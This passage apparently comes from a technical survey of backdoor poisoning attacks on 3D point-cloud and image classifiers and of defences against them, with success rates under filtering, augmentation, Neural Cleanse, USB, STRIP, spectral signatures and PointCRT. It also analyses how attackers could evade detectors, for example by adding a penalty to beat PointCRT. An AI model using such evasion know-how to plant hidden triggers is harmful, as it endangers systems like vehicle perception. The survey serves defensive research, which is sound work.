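If $L=0.1$, an average neighbour distance of 0.05 stays between about 0.045 and 0.055. Random sampling alone causes variation of this size. A point that moves 0.2 away from the surface has an average neighbour distance of around 0.2, which is easy to detect. PointBA-O's trigger is a rotation, which changes no distances, so SOR cannot detect it.

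IRBA comes closest to this description because its stretching varies gradually across the shape. The spectral triggers are less smooth, but they move points only slightly, and averaging over 60 neighbours hides much of the remaining irregularity. UAtt3D spaces points more evenly than in a clean cloud, which leaves few outliers to delete. Deleting some points also has little effect on a trigger that covers the whole shape, because the remaining points still carry it.

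iBA's trigger depends on each object's shape, so a user also cannot remove it by subtracting one standard pattern from every copy. A user who suspects a fixed rotation, by contrast, can turn every object back.

SOR can weaken learned triggers. When Ning and colleagues applied it to KITTI's sparse laser scans, iBA's success rate on PointNet fell from 86.1% to 75.4%.

### Rotation and other augmentations

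Data augmentation changes the training shapes at random while keeping their labels. Random rotation should break PointBA-O through benign guidance, because it gives the network correctly labelled shapes at the trigger's angle. In *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, rotation cut the success rate of PointBA-O on DGCNN from 89.83% to 2.66%. The success rate of UAtt3D only fell from 92.06% to 91.82%, and was 92.42% when the augmentation also included jitter, scaling and shifts.

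Random rotation during training must cover a wide enough range of angles to counter a rotation trigger. Gao and colleagues poisoned data with a 10-degree rotation, then trained with random rotations from three ranges. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with a range of 0 to 10 degrees, 11.7% with 0 to 20 degrees and 3.4% with 0 to 360 degrees. With the narrowest range, clean shapes are rotated by 0 to 10 degrees and poisoned ones by 10 to 20, so the two groups hardly overlap. Doubling the range gives many clean shapes the same angles as poisoned ones.

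Feng and colleagues tested augmentations one at a time on PointNet++ and ModelNet40, with rotations of at most 10 degrees. The table gives success rates.

| Augmentation | PointBA-I | PointBA-O | IRBA | IBAPC | SPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Rotation, one axis | 99.0% | 7.7% | 97.7% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Rotation, three axes | 99.1% | 30.5% | 92.8% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
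| Scaling | 99.6% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 98.3% |
| Shift | 99.0% | 96.1% | 97.9% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Dropout of up to 20% of points | 99.4% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| Jitter | 98.7% | 95.1% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |

Only jitter, which adds independent noise to every coordinate, noticeably weakens the two learned triggers. Rotations, shifts and uniform scaling leave the links between neighbouring points unchanged, so a spectral trigger keeps its mix of frequencies. Jitter adds roughness that can mask the trigger.

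SPBA's 95.0% success rate under jitter is surprisingly high, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate typically moves a point by about 0.035, while SPBA's Chamfer distance on this network implies movements of only about 0.011. Joint training may have produced a stronger trigger once the training data was noisy. Feng and colleagues report accuracy and success for these runs but not the Chamfer distance, so their results would not reveal a loss of stealth. Augmentation is also an odd defence to test against SPBA. The attacker controls training and could leave the augmentation out, so filtering a finished model's inputs is the more relevant test.

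Bian and colleagues report that iBA achieved success rates of at least 99.3% on DGCNN under each of six similar augmentations. In the same tests, three-axis rotation of up to 10 degrees reduced IRBA's success rate from 81.6% to 53.8%.

Ning and colleagues trained PointNet on KITTI with 5% of the data poisoned, using harsher settings and adding one operation at a time. Each row below includes the operations in the rows above it.

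| Operations | PointBA-I | PointBA-O | IRBA | iBA | SRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 62.8% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 98.7% |
| SOR | 0.03% | 61.7% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| Rotation up to 20°, one axis | 0.4% | 1.0% | 70.7% | 75.9% | 99.5% |
| Rotation up to 360°, all axes | 4.3% | 1.3% | 50.3% | 11.1% | 99.8% |
| Scaling, shift and dropout | 5.2% | 1.0% | 39.7% | 10.7% | 99.5% |
| Jitter | 4.5% | 1.5% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

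Free rotation reduces iBA's attack success rate from 75.9% to 11.1%, and the hand-designed IRBA remains more effective at every later step. iBA's resistance to augmentation therefore depends heavily on the test. iBA is least effective against PointNet, and a network that has to recognise cars in any orientation may have little capacity left to learn faint distortions. However, free rotation also lowered benign accuracy from 84.3% to 76.0% with iBA's poisoned data, and a user whose sensor only records upright cars has little reason to accept that loss.

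Gao and colleagues stacked the same kinds of operation on PointNet++ and ModelNet10, where IRBA fell more slowly, from 98.1% to 47.5%.

SRBA is unaffected because its trigger is in the reflection intensity, and all these operations act on coordinates. This advantage may be smaller for a trigger in the surface normals, because a user who rotates a shape should rotate its normals too, which also rotates the direction of the shift.

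### Resampling and smoothing

Random deletion of points is a weak defence even against clusters. Xiang and colleagues' victim models kept a random 1,024 of 2,048 points, so five inserted points would all disappear only about 3% of the time ($0.5^5$), and 32 almost never would. In Gao and colleagues' tests, random sampling during training left the attack success rate at 100% for the sphere trigger and 96.7% for IRBA.

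Bian and colleagues also tried two defences designed for test-time attacks, DUP-Net and a low-pass filter that removes fine detail from the shape's spherical harmonics. DUP-Net reduced iBA's success rate on DGCNN from 99.5% to 89.7%, and the filter reduced it to 88.3%. The researchers attribute the remaining success to iBA's emphasis on middle frequencies, which such smoothing largely preserves.

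The sphere's success rate under DUP-Net was 100% in Bian and colleagues' test but 14.4% in Gao and colleagues'. SOR, the first step in DUP-Net, may have used few neighbours in one test and many in the other.

UAtt3D's trigger is an even arrangement of points, so it should be vulnerable to resampling. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* resampled the attacked clouds in four ways and measured the backdoor's success rate.

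| Resampling method | DGCNN | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest point sampling | 93.47% | 98.72% |
| Random sampling | 95.55% | 98.50% |
| Voxel grid (about one point per small cube) | 94.49% | 98.81% |
| Midpoint upsampling | 94.19% | 66.15% |

Every DGCNN figure is higher than the 92.06% measured without resampling. The only large drop is for PointNet++ with midpoint upsampling, which adds points halfway between neighbouring points.

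The paper argues that UAtt3D does not depend strictly on even spacing, because the attack moves a shape's features away from their original region and uneven points do not bring them back. However, the resampling test is less demanding than it looks, because midpoint upsampling is the only one of the four methods that puts points close together by design. Random sampling preserves part of the even spacing, since deleting points cannot create close pairs, and farthest point sampling and the voxel grid both favour well-spaced points. PointNet++ may be more sensitive to upsampling than DGCNN because it can group points within a fixed radius, and extra points make those groups denser. Benign accuracy after upsampling would help to show whether the method removes the trigger or only makes the network less accurate overall.

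Drawing a new random sample from a reconstructed surface would be a stronger test. Resampling the clean training shapes evenly while keeping their labels would also be a stronger test. This resampling is the equivalent of rotation augmentation for this trigger.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training objective with

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(X,y)}\ \max_{\Delta\in S}\ L\big(f_\theta(X+\Delta),\,y\big)$$

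where $S$ is the set of changes that the defender considers possible. For each shape, the inner step looks for the change that causes the greatest loss, and the outer step teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. If $S$ contains a change that activates the backdoor, this is a form of benign guidance.

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports that adversarial training lowers UAtt3D's success rate by 9.54%. The paper does not state whether this figure is for the backdoor or the test-time attack, and it gives neither the victim network nor the starting rate. Most of the neighbouring results concern the backdoor, but adversarial training is a standard defence against test-time attacks. The paper elsewhere describes a fall from 89.83% to 2.17% as 87.66%, which suggests that the 9.54% is also in percentage points. If so, and if the figure is for the backdoor on DGCNN, the success rate would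 fall from 92.06% to about 82.5%.

The paper's explanation is that the inner step is unlikely to produce an evenly spaced cloud. By the same reasoning, adversarial training could be more effective against a faint trigger such as SPBA's, since even a modest limit on point movements would allow it. The papers on IRBA, iBA and SPBA do not test this defence.

### Defenders who know the attack

The defenders so far used standard operations without knowing which trigger to expect. Three papers also tested defenders with some knowledge of the attack.

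Gao and colleagues' defender knows that the attacker used IRBA but not the exact settings, and augments the training data with random deformations of the same kind. On ModelNet10, this reduced IRBA's success rate from 98.1% to 55.4–79.8% with angles up to 10 degrees and enlargement up to tenfold, and to 81.3–90.9% with angles up to 5 degrees and enlargement up to fivefold. IRBA's own settings, 5 degrees and fivefold, are at the upper limit of the narrower ranges, so the explanation for their weaker effect may be the same as for the 10-degree rotation. A defender who knew the method but averaged the anchors equally achieved much less, with success rates of 89.2% to 98.1%.

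To defend against SRBA, Ning and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the extra features of all points during training. When the trigger shifts between 200 and 800 points per shape, the attack still succeeds 73% to 84% of the time. When it shifts all 1,024 points, success falls to 39.3% on ModelNet10 and 32.9% on KITTI. Ning and colleagues call the defence ineffective, which fits the results for partial shifts better than those for the full shift. If they add the same random amount to every point, as their description seems to imply, the noise closely imitates a full shift but cannot reproduce a cloud in which only some points have changed. An attacker can therefore avoid the drop in success by leaving some points unchanged.

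Bian and colleagues consider a defender who passes the entire training set through an autoencoder or a deformation, keeps the labels and trains on the results. The table covers five levels of the defender's knowledge about iBA on ModelNet10. An undefended DGCNN had a benign accuracy of 94.0% and an attack success rate of 99.5%.

| What the defender applies to the training set | Benign accuracy | Success rate |
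|---|---|---|
| IRBA's deformation (a wrong guess) | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| A diffusion autoencoder | 93.4% | 21.6% |
| iBA's folding autoencoder, trained with Chamfer loss only | 71.1% | 5.6% |
| iBA's own trigger at half strength | 88.9% | 18.0% |
| iBA's own trigger at full strength | 76.3% | 2.1% |

A defender who knows the exact trigger can nearly eliminate the backdoor, but accuracy falls by almost 18 points, presumably because the network trains only on distorted copies. The diffusion autoencoder is more practical because it makes copies closer to the originals, lowers accuracy by less than one point and does not require the defender to know much about the attack. It reduced the attack success rate to 2.8% for PointBA-O and 6.5% for IRBA, but only to 57.8% for the sphere trigger. Bian and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on clean shapes reconstructs triggered ones badly, which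 damages the trigger.

Combining the diffusion autoencoder with SOR would address the autoencoder's main weakness, the sphere trigger, although the paper does not report that combination. A user also needs an autoencoder from a trustworthy source. Bian and colleagues do not determine how well one trained on the poisoned dataset would work.

### Printing and scanning an object

To work on a physical object, a trigger must survive scanning, which discards any signal that lies only in the arrangement of the points.

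Bian and colleagues simulated this for iBA without printing anything. They removed outliers from the triggered clouds, joined the remaining points into a surface and sampled it again. With 1,024 evenly distributed points, as a handheld scanner would produce, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 66.1%, and accuracy on clean shapes fell from 94.0% to 85.0%. Much of iBA's effect therefore comes from the altered surface, but some comes from the arrangement of the points.

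They also simulated a vehicle's laser scanner by keeping only ten horizontal layers of points. The success rate was 89.9%, but this is hard to interpret because clean accuracy was 41.5%. A network that misclassifies most shapes may label many of them "table", the target label, without any trigger. The share of clean scans labelled "table" would show how much the trigger adds to the success rate. The simulation also leaves out self-occlusion, in which the front of an object hides its back.

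PCBA needs only a second object nearby, such as a ball, whereas an iBA attacker would have to manufacture a distorted version of the whole object. Xiang and colleagues imitated the side of a ball that faces a scanner by placing random points on half a sphere. They added this digital ball to real laser scans of street scenes from KITTI, and the average success rate was between 88.6% and 92.8%, depending on the network. They expect a real ball to have roughly the same point density as the person carrying it, since one scanner measures both. The similar density would help the ball pass an outlier filter.

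*STONE*'s experiment with a displaced sphere suggests that a real ball would also have to be in roughly the right place, unless the attacker had varied the ball's position in the poisoned data.

SPBA, which Feng and colleagues tested only digitally, would be harder to print. With PointNet++, its trigger would move points by about one or two millimetres on an object 20 centimetres long, so printing or scanning errors could be as large as those movements. The spectral offset is also defined only at the original points, so the attacker would have to construct a surface between them before printing. Bian and colleagues' simulated scan would be a quick first test for both SPBA and IBAPC, provided the attacker applies the trigger before the scan and does not recompute it on the new points.

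## Detecting triggered inputs and backdoored models

A detector tests whether a model contains a backdoor or whether an input carries a trigger, whereas filters and augmentation treat every shape alike. Every detector relies on an assumption about how triggers behave, and many of these assumptions are based on the small, fixed patches used in early image attacks. A learned trigger that breaks the assumption can evade the detector even if the attacker did not plan for that detector.

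### What the defender has to work with

BackdoorBench (Wu et al.) classifies defences by the stage at which they act and by what they need. Spectral signatures, for example, requires the poisoned training set, while Neural Cleanse requires only the trained model and some clean samples. One version of STRIP screens a training set, and another screens each input to a trained model.

A user who downloads a dataset and trains on it can try all three. Victims of LIRA, IBAPC, SPBA and 3TPS receive only a finished model, so they can't use methods that search the training data for poisoned samples.

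### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on image classifiers, assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, so that an unusually small patch can send any image there. For each class $t$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that turn clean images $x$ into class $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

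The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the image there, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The sum of the mask values, $s_t=\|m\|_1$, is the size of the reconstructed trigger. The defender then computes an anomaly index for each class:

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-M|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j-M|}$$

$M$ is the median size over all classes, and the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A class is suspicious if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 9, 44, 47, 49, 50, 52, 53, 55, 57 and 60. The median is 51 and the median absolute deviation from it is 4, so the class with size 9 has an index of $42/5.93\approx7.1$, while the next highest index is 1.5.

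Doan and colleagues reverse this rule in the LIRA paper, saying that an index below 2 indicates a backdoor. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) correctly states that a model is suspicious if an exceptionally small trigger exists. The error does not change the outcome, since LIRA's index was below 2 on all four datasets and Neural Cleanse therefore missed it on all of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the index was lower than for a clean model.

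Doan and colleagues consider this result impressive because they classify LIRA as a patch-based attack, the type that Neural Cleanse is designed to find. But LIRA's noise covers the whole image, so it is only loosely comparable to a small patch.

Neural Cleanse likely struggles with LIRA because LIRA computes different noise for each image, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on all of them. In LIRA's all-to-all version, every class is also a target, so no class need stand out from the rest. The faintness of the noise probably does not explain the result. On a 32×32 image, a mask of 0.01 at every pixel has a total size of about 10. If the image's pixels are mid-grey and the pattern's are black or white, this mask changes each pixel by 0.005, which is LIRA's limit. Neural Cleanse could therefore represent one pattern of LIRA's strength with a total mask size comparable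 to that of a 2×2 patch.

AdvDoor uses one pattern for all images. Zhang and colleagues report that existing detectors caught about 37% of their backdoored models, but every model with a patch trigger. The strength of the perturbation may help the attacker avoid detection. Under the same assumptions, a universal perturbation of 8 levels out of 255, the limit that Phan and colleagues used, would need a mask of about 0.063 at every pixel, or 64 in total. Triggers reconstructed for ordinary classes in clean CIFAR-10 models have a size of about 52, so one of 64 would not look suspicious.

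The 37% is also hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged 37% of clean models as well would provide no information.

### Universal perturbations as detectors

Xu and colleagues built a detector, USB, from the same kind of perturbation that AdvDoor uses as a trigger. They argue that Neural Cleanse often starts from a random pattern and then changes mainly the mask, so it has difficulty finding a carefully designed trigger. It may also reconstruct a natural feature of the class, such as the wings of an aeroplane, instead of the trigger. USB works as follows:

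1. For each class, use DeepFool steps on about 300 clean images to build a universal perturbation that sends at least 60% of them to that class.
2. Split the perturbation into a pattern and a mask, and adjust both for 500 steps. The loss rewards the target label, similarity to the clean image and a small mask.
3. Compare the sizes across classes and flag any class whose perturbation is unusually small.

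In one model with a patch backdoor, the perturbation size was 4.49 for the target class and averaged 53.76 for the other classes. The next table shows how many backdoored CIFAR-10 models each method detected. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse, and Latent Backdoor uses a 4×4 patch.

| Attack | Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 patch | 50 | 45 | 45 | 49 |
| 3×3 patch | 50 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
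| Latent Backdoor | 15 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Input-Aware | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

On 65 clean models, TABOR raised one false alarm and the other two methods raised none.

Input-Aware is the closest of these attacks to LIRA, because it also trains a generator with the victim model and gives each image a different trigger. USB's perfect score suggests that sample-specific triggers can still leave a shortcut that one universal perturbation exploits. Xu and colleagues did not test LIRA, so it is unclear whether a shortcut created by its much fainter noise would be easier or harder to find than one created by Input-Aware's visible triggers.

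In the Input-Aware result, Neural Cleanse classified all 15 models as clean even though the average size of its reconstructed trigger was 0.0, which should have looked extremely suspicious. The search may have produced an empty mask for every class, so no class stood out. If so, the search settings may explain the failure more than the attack does.

USB is also faster. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it took 267 seconds per model, compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse and 2,129 for TABOR. Xu and colleagues suggest computing the initial perturbation once and reusing it on models with a similar architecture. But a perturbation computed on one model contains no information about a backdoor in another, so the second step would have to find the shortcut alone.

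USB's performance against AdvDoor is hard to predict. Poisoning should strengthen the effect of AdvDoor's perturbation, so a smaller one should be enough to reach the target class. But USB assumes an all-to-one attack, and AdvDoor redirects only one source class. A method that searches each pair of classes would suit it better. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier image detector that does this, looking for a pair with an abnormally small additive perturbation.

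*Detection of backdoor attacks using targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also builds its detector on such perturbations. *ABDP* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues) instead uses untargeted attacks to decide whether a model has a backdoor and to identify its target class. This can work if the resulting misclassifications concentrate in that class. *ABDP* then trains a clean model from the contaminated data without clean samples, so the defender must have the training set.

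### STRIP and Grad-CAM

STRIP examines inputs one at a time. The defender blends a suspect image with $N$ clean images and records the class probabilities $p_{nk}$ that the model gives to each blend. The average entropy measures how much uncertainty there is in these predictions:

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk}$$

The defender assumes that a trigger still dominates the prediction after the input is blended with another image. If the model gives nearly all the probability to the target class for every blend, the entropy of its predictions is close to zero. Blends of two ordinary images usually confuse the model, and with ten classes the entropy can reach 3.3 bits. The defender flags inputs whose entropy is below a threshold set on clean images.

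LIRA violates this assumption. Its victim model has learned to respond to noise computed for the whole image, so noise computed for one image may not suit a blend of two. Blending by averaging also halves the noise. Doan and colleagues found that triggered and clean images had about the same range of entropy on all four datasets. They compared the distributions by eye and did not report how many triggered images STRIP would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

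Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that influence a prediction. It takes the feature maps $F_k$ from a late layer and weights each one by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that map:

$$\mathrm{map}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kF_k\Big)$$

Someone checking heat maps for a backdoor looks for a small, irrelevant region that is highlighted, such as a patch in an otherwise empty corner. LIRA's noise is not confined to such a region, and the victim model's heat maps for clean and triggered images are almost the same. Doan and colleagues attribute this to the noise being so faint that it changes the model's features very little.

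This explanation cannot hold for every layer. The victim model gives the two images different labels, so their features must separate before the output. Doan's group later designed the Wasserstein Backdoor to reduce this separation. The similar heat maps show only that the network relies on roughly the same regions in both images.

### Spectral signatures and the training data

Spectral signatures assumes that the triggered samples in the target class have different features from the genuine ones. For every training sample with a given label, the defender takes the features $h_i$ from a trained model, subtracts their mean $\bar h$ and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each sample then receives the score

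$$s_i=\langle h_i-\bar h,\,v\rangle^2$$

The defender deletes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues report that existing detectors caught less than 29% of AdvDoor's triggered training images, compared with more than 80% of images with a patch. This may be because AdvDoor's trigger, a universal adversarial perturbation, already pushes an image towards the target class, so its features lie closer to those of genuine samples from that class.

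In 3D, *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* tested spectral signatures against UAtt3D. After filtering and retraining, the attack still succeeded 87.19% of the time. The paper does not name the victim network for this test. If it was DGCNN, where the attack succeeded 92.06% of the time without a defence, the filter lowered the success rate by about five percentage points.

The high poisoning rate may explain much of this result. Poisoning 5% of ModelNet40 gives the target class about 492 triggered shapes, while an average class has only 246 genuine ones. Suppose the two groups are a distance $D$ apart in feature space. The mean lies closer to the larger group, at $D/3$ from the triggered shapes and $2D/3$ from the genuine ones. The score squares this distance, so the genuine shapes score four times as high as the triggered ones and the defender deletes them first.

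In that case the filter would fail even if the triggered shapes separated perfectly from the clean data. The paper does not report how many triggered shapes the filter removed, or the results of the same test with a fixed trigger. Repeating the test at a 1% poisoning rate, or about 98 shapes, would make the triggered shapes a minority in an average class and test the detector more fairly.

### Trigger reconstruction for point clouds

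Neural Cleanse uses a mask over pixels, which point clouds don't have, so it cannot be applied to them without changes. Xiang and colleagues introduced the PCBA attack and reported that it evades anomaly detectors for point clouds. They later designed a method for reconstructing its trigger. In their setting, the defender has the trained model and ten clean shapes per class, but no training data.

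The method assumes that a backdoor makes it possible to change the label of most shapes in a class by adding points at one nearby location. The form of the cluster matters little to PCBA, so the defender searches with a single point. For each possible source class $s$, the search minimises

$$l(c)=\sum_{X\in D_s}\Big[h_s(X\cup\{c\})-\max_{k\ne s}h_k(X\cup\{c\})\Big]+\lambda\sum_{X\in D_s}d(c,X)$$

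where $h_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$, $D_s$ contains the clean shapes of class $s$, and $d(c,X)$ is the distance from $c$ to the shape. The aim is to find the closest location that changes the label of at least 90% of the shapes. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ in the same way as PCBA's.

The search accepts any wrong label, and the most common one becomes the suspected target class. ModelNet40 therefore requires 40 searches instead of the 1,560 needed to cover every ordered pair of classes. Accepting any wrong label also helps because point-cloud classifiers are often robust enough that no nearby point can push most shapes of one class into a particular other class.

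### Telling planted backdoors from natural weaknesses

A short distance does not prove an attack, because some clean models can misclassify most shapes of a class as a similar class when one point is added near them. Xiang and colleagues call this an intrinsic backdoor and use two further measurements to rule it out.

The location of an intrinsic backdoor tends to be close to shapes of the target class as well, perhaps because the added point makes the object look more like one of them. The best location also varies from shape to shape, whereas a planted backdoor has one location for all of them. The defender therefore repeats the search for each clean shape separately and combines the results into

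$$r(s)=w(s)\,\frac{r_t(s)}{r_s(s)}$$

Here $r_s$ is the average distance from the common location to shapes of the source class, and $r_t$ is the average distance from it to shapes of the suspected target class. The weight $w$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the classes, measures how closely the directions of the individual locations agree with the direction of the common one. A planted backdoor should give a small $r_s$, a large $r_t$ and a large $w$, and so an unusually large $r$.

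To decide what counts as unusual, the defender fits a Gamma distribution to the values of $r$, leaving out the largest and any others with the same suspected target. If $G$ is the cumulative distribution, $K$ the number of classes and $J$ the number left out, the p-value is

$$pv=1-G(r_{\max})^{K-J}$$

With $K=40$ and $J=2$, a p-value below 0.05 requires $G(r_{\max})$ to exceed $0.95^{1/38}\approx0.9987$, so the largest value must lie in the top 0.13% of the fitted distribution.

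Xiang and colleagues tested nine models backdoored with PCBA (seven PointNets, a PointNet++ and a DGCNN) and nine clean counterparts. The following counts come from their p-values, using a threshold of 0.05.

| Statistic | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $1/r_s$ (distance to the source class only) | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| $r_t/r_s$ | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| $w/r_s$ | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
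| $w\,r_t/r_s$ (full method) | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The full method detected eight of the nine backdoored models and identified the correct target class in each. It narrowly missed the ninth, with a p-value of 0.054. Distance alone would have raised false alarms on almost half of the clean models. The full method raised none, but nine clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 28%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in nine tests.

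PCBA optimises the location of its trigger, so the detector does catch a learned trigger here. But the method looks for inserted points, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction defences have to match how the trigger is embedded in the input. IBAPC, SPBA, iBA and UAtt3D move or replace points across the shape, so there is no obvious reason for one added point to change the label.

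An all-to-one sphere trigger such as PointBA-I's could cause a different problem. Nearly every source class would point to the same target, so the defender would exclude nearly all the values when fitting the distribution, leaving too few for a meaningful p-value. The defender could still notice that 39 classes share one target, which is itself a strong warning sign.

A similar search could in principle find SPBA's trigger. The defender could freeze the model, optimise a table of 96 spectral numbers for each class and check whether one class needs much smaller values than the others. This would be a 3D counterpart of USB. iBA's trigger would be harder to reconstruct because it comes from a whole network rather than a short list of numbers.

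### PointCRT: how much damage changes the label

*PointCRT* (2023) detects triggered inputs to a trained model using only the model's predicted labels. It was the first such detector for point clouds to make no assumption about the trigger's form. The paper reports that detectors of this kind designed for images do not work well on point clouds.

The defender damages the suspect shape in several ways, such as deleting points or adding noise, and increases the severity step by step. For each type of damage, the defender records the lowest severity that changes the predicted label. Together these numbers form a corruption robustness score:

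$$R(X)=(r_1,\dots,r_q),\qquad r_j=\min\{\ell:\ f(C_j^{\ell}(X))\ne f(X)\}$$

The function $C_j^{\ell}$ applies damage of type $j$ at severity $\ell$. A nonlinear classifier then decides whether the severities at which the label changes look normal. A clean chair might lose its label at severity 3 under noise and 4 under deletion. A chair with a sphere added might keep the label "toilet" at every severity, because the sphere is still recognisable when the chair no longer is.

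The method assumes that clean shapes have similar scores on any backdoored model, while triggered shapes have unusual ones. The paper reports an average AUC above 0.934 and an average F1 score above 0.864, with improvements of 18% to 28% on ModelNet40. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that are actually triggered with the share of triggered inputs that the detector catches.

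Feng and colleagues later ran PointCRT on two learned triggers and three fixed ones. Higher numbers mean that the detector works better.

| Trigger | Type | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I (sphere) | Fixed | 95.94% | 97.52% |
| IRBA (uneven stretching) | Fixed | 93.98% | 95.75% |
| IBAPC (whole-cloud spectral) | Learned | 92.84% | 92.93% |
| SPBA (patch-wise spectral) | Learned | 87.76% | 87.89% |
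| PointBA-O (rotation) | Fixed | 72.89% | 77.76% |

The hand-designed rotation is by far the hardest trigger to detect. SPBA is second, but PointCRT still detects it well, and IBAPC is only slightly harder to detect than IRBA. People rated both spectral triggers as less suspicious than the rotation, so a trigger that is hard for people to see can still be easy for a program to detect.

PointCRT may rely on the same robustness that helps IBAPC and SPBA survive augmentation. If a triggered shape keeps the target label under more severe corruption than a clean shape can take before losing its own label, its score looks abnormal. A more fragile trigger might escape PointCRT but would be easier to remove by preprocessing. The rotation trigger partly avoids this trade-off, because a rotated object keeps the same surface and point spacing and may lose its label at ordinary corruption severities.

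Neither spectral attack was trained to avoid PointCRT. An attacker who controls training could add a penalty that makes the scores of triggered shapes resemble those of clean ones, although they would first need to replace the minimum in the definition with a smooth substitute. The results above therefore apply to attackers who do not try to evade this detector.

The detection rates also look less adequate for everyday use, where triggered inputs may be rare. If half the test inputs carry SPBA's trigger and the two kinds of error are equally common, an F1 of 87.8% means PointCRT misses about 12% of triggered shapes and flags about 12% of clean ones. At these error rates, if only one input in 1,000 carried the trigger, a user would face more than 100 false alarms for each correct one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggered shapes.

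### STRIP and heat maps in 3D

For point clouds, STRIP overlays the suspect shape with clean ones. Ning and colleagues explain that the method assumes the model still predicts the target label after the overlay. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports that UAtt3D resists STRIP better than the attacks it was compared with, on both DGCNN and PointNet++.

This is plausible because overlaying a second cloud puts points from the two shapes close together, which disturbs UAtt3D's even spacing. A sphere in an otherwise empty corner stays intact when another object is added in the middle of the cube, so it fits STRIP's assumption much better.

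Feng and colleagues used a 3D version of a heat map, with gradients identifying the 40 points that contributed most to each prediction. The marked points clearly revealed PointBA-I's spherical trigger, but with SPBA they were distributed much as in a clean model. SPBA changes about 452 points, so 40 marked points can show only a small part of its trigger. The test also relies on a person's judgement, and Feng and colleagues do not give a detection rate.

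### Restoring the shape from another source

Feng and colleagues also describe a defence that rebuilds a point cloud using another kind of data about the same object, such as a photograph. It is mainly meant to remove triggers, but a defender could also detect them by comparing the model's predictions before and after rebuilding. A change from "toilet" to "chair" would suggest that the original cloud carried a trigger.

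This defence assumes that the attacker altered only the point cloud. That would be true of a digital trigger such as SPBA's or UAtt3D's, which doesn't appear in a photograph of the real object. But if a pedestrian carries a physical trigger such as PCBA's ball, the ball appears in the photograph too, and an accurate restoration would include it. The defender also needs a trustworthy second sensor and a restoration model without a backdoor.

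### Missing tests

Existing tests cover only a few combinations of detector and learned 3D trigger. Xiang and colleagues tested trigger reconstruction only on PCBA, and nobody appears to have adapted it to IBAPC, SPBA, iBA or UAtt3D. Feng and colleagues' PointCRT comparison leaves out iBA, UAtt3D and SRBA. SRBA's trigger is in the extra point features, so corrupting only the coordinates would leave the trigger intact, and PointCRT might detect SRBA easily.

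Feng and colleagues did not try cross-modal restoration on SPBA. The spectral signatures method is less relevant to SPBA and IBAPC, since their victims never receive the training data. It is better suited to UAtt3D and iBA, which poison the training data, because a user could look for the poisoned shapes before training.

Most of these detectors also depend on class labels. Yang and colleagues note that research on 3D backdoors has focused on classifiers, whereas their attack makes an autoencoder output a chosen shape. An autoencoder has no classes for Neural Cleanse to compare and no predicted label for PointCRT to track. A defender could instead damage or overlay the input and check whether the output shape changes unusually little, but this would require a new detector and threshold.
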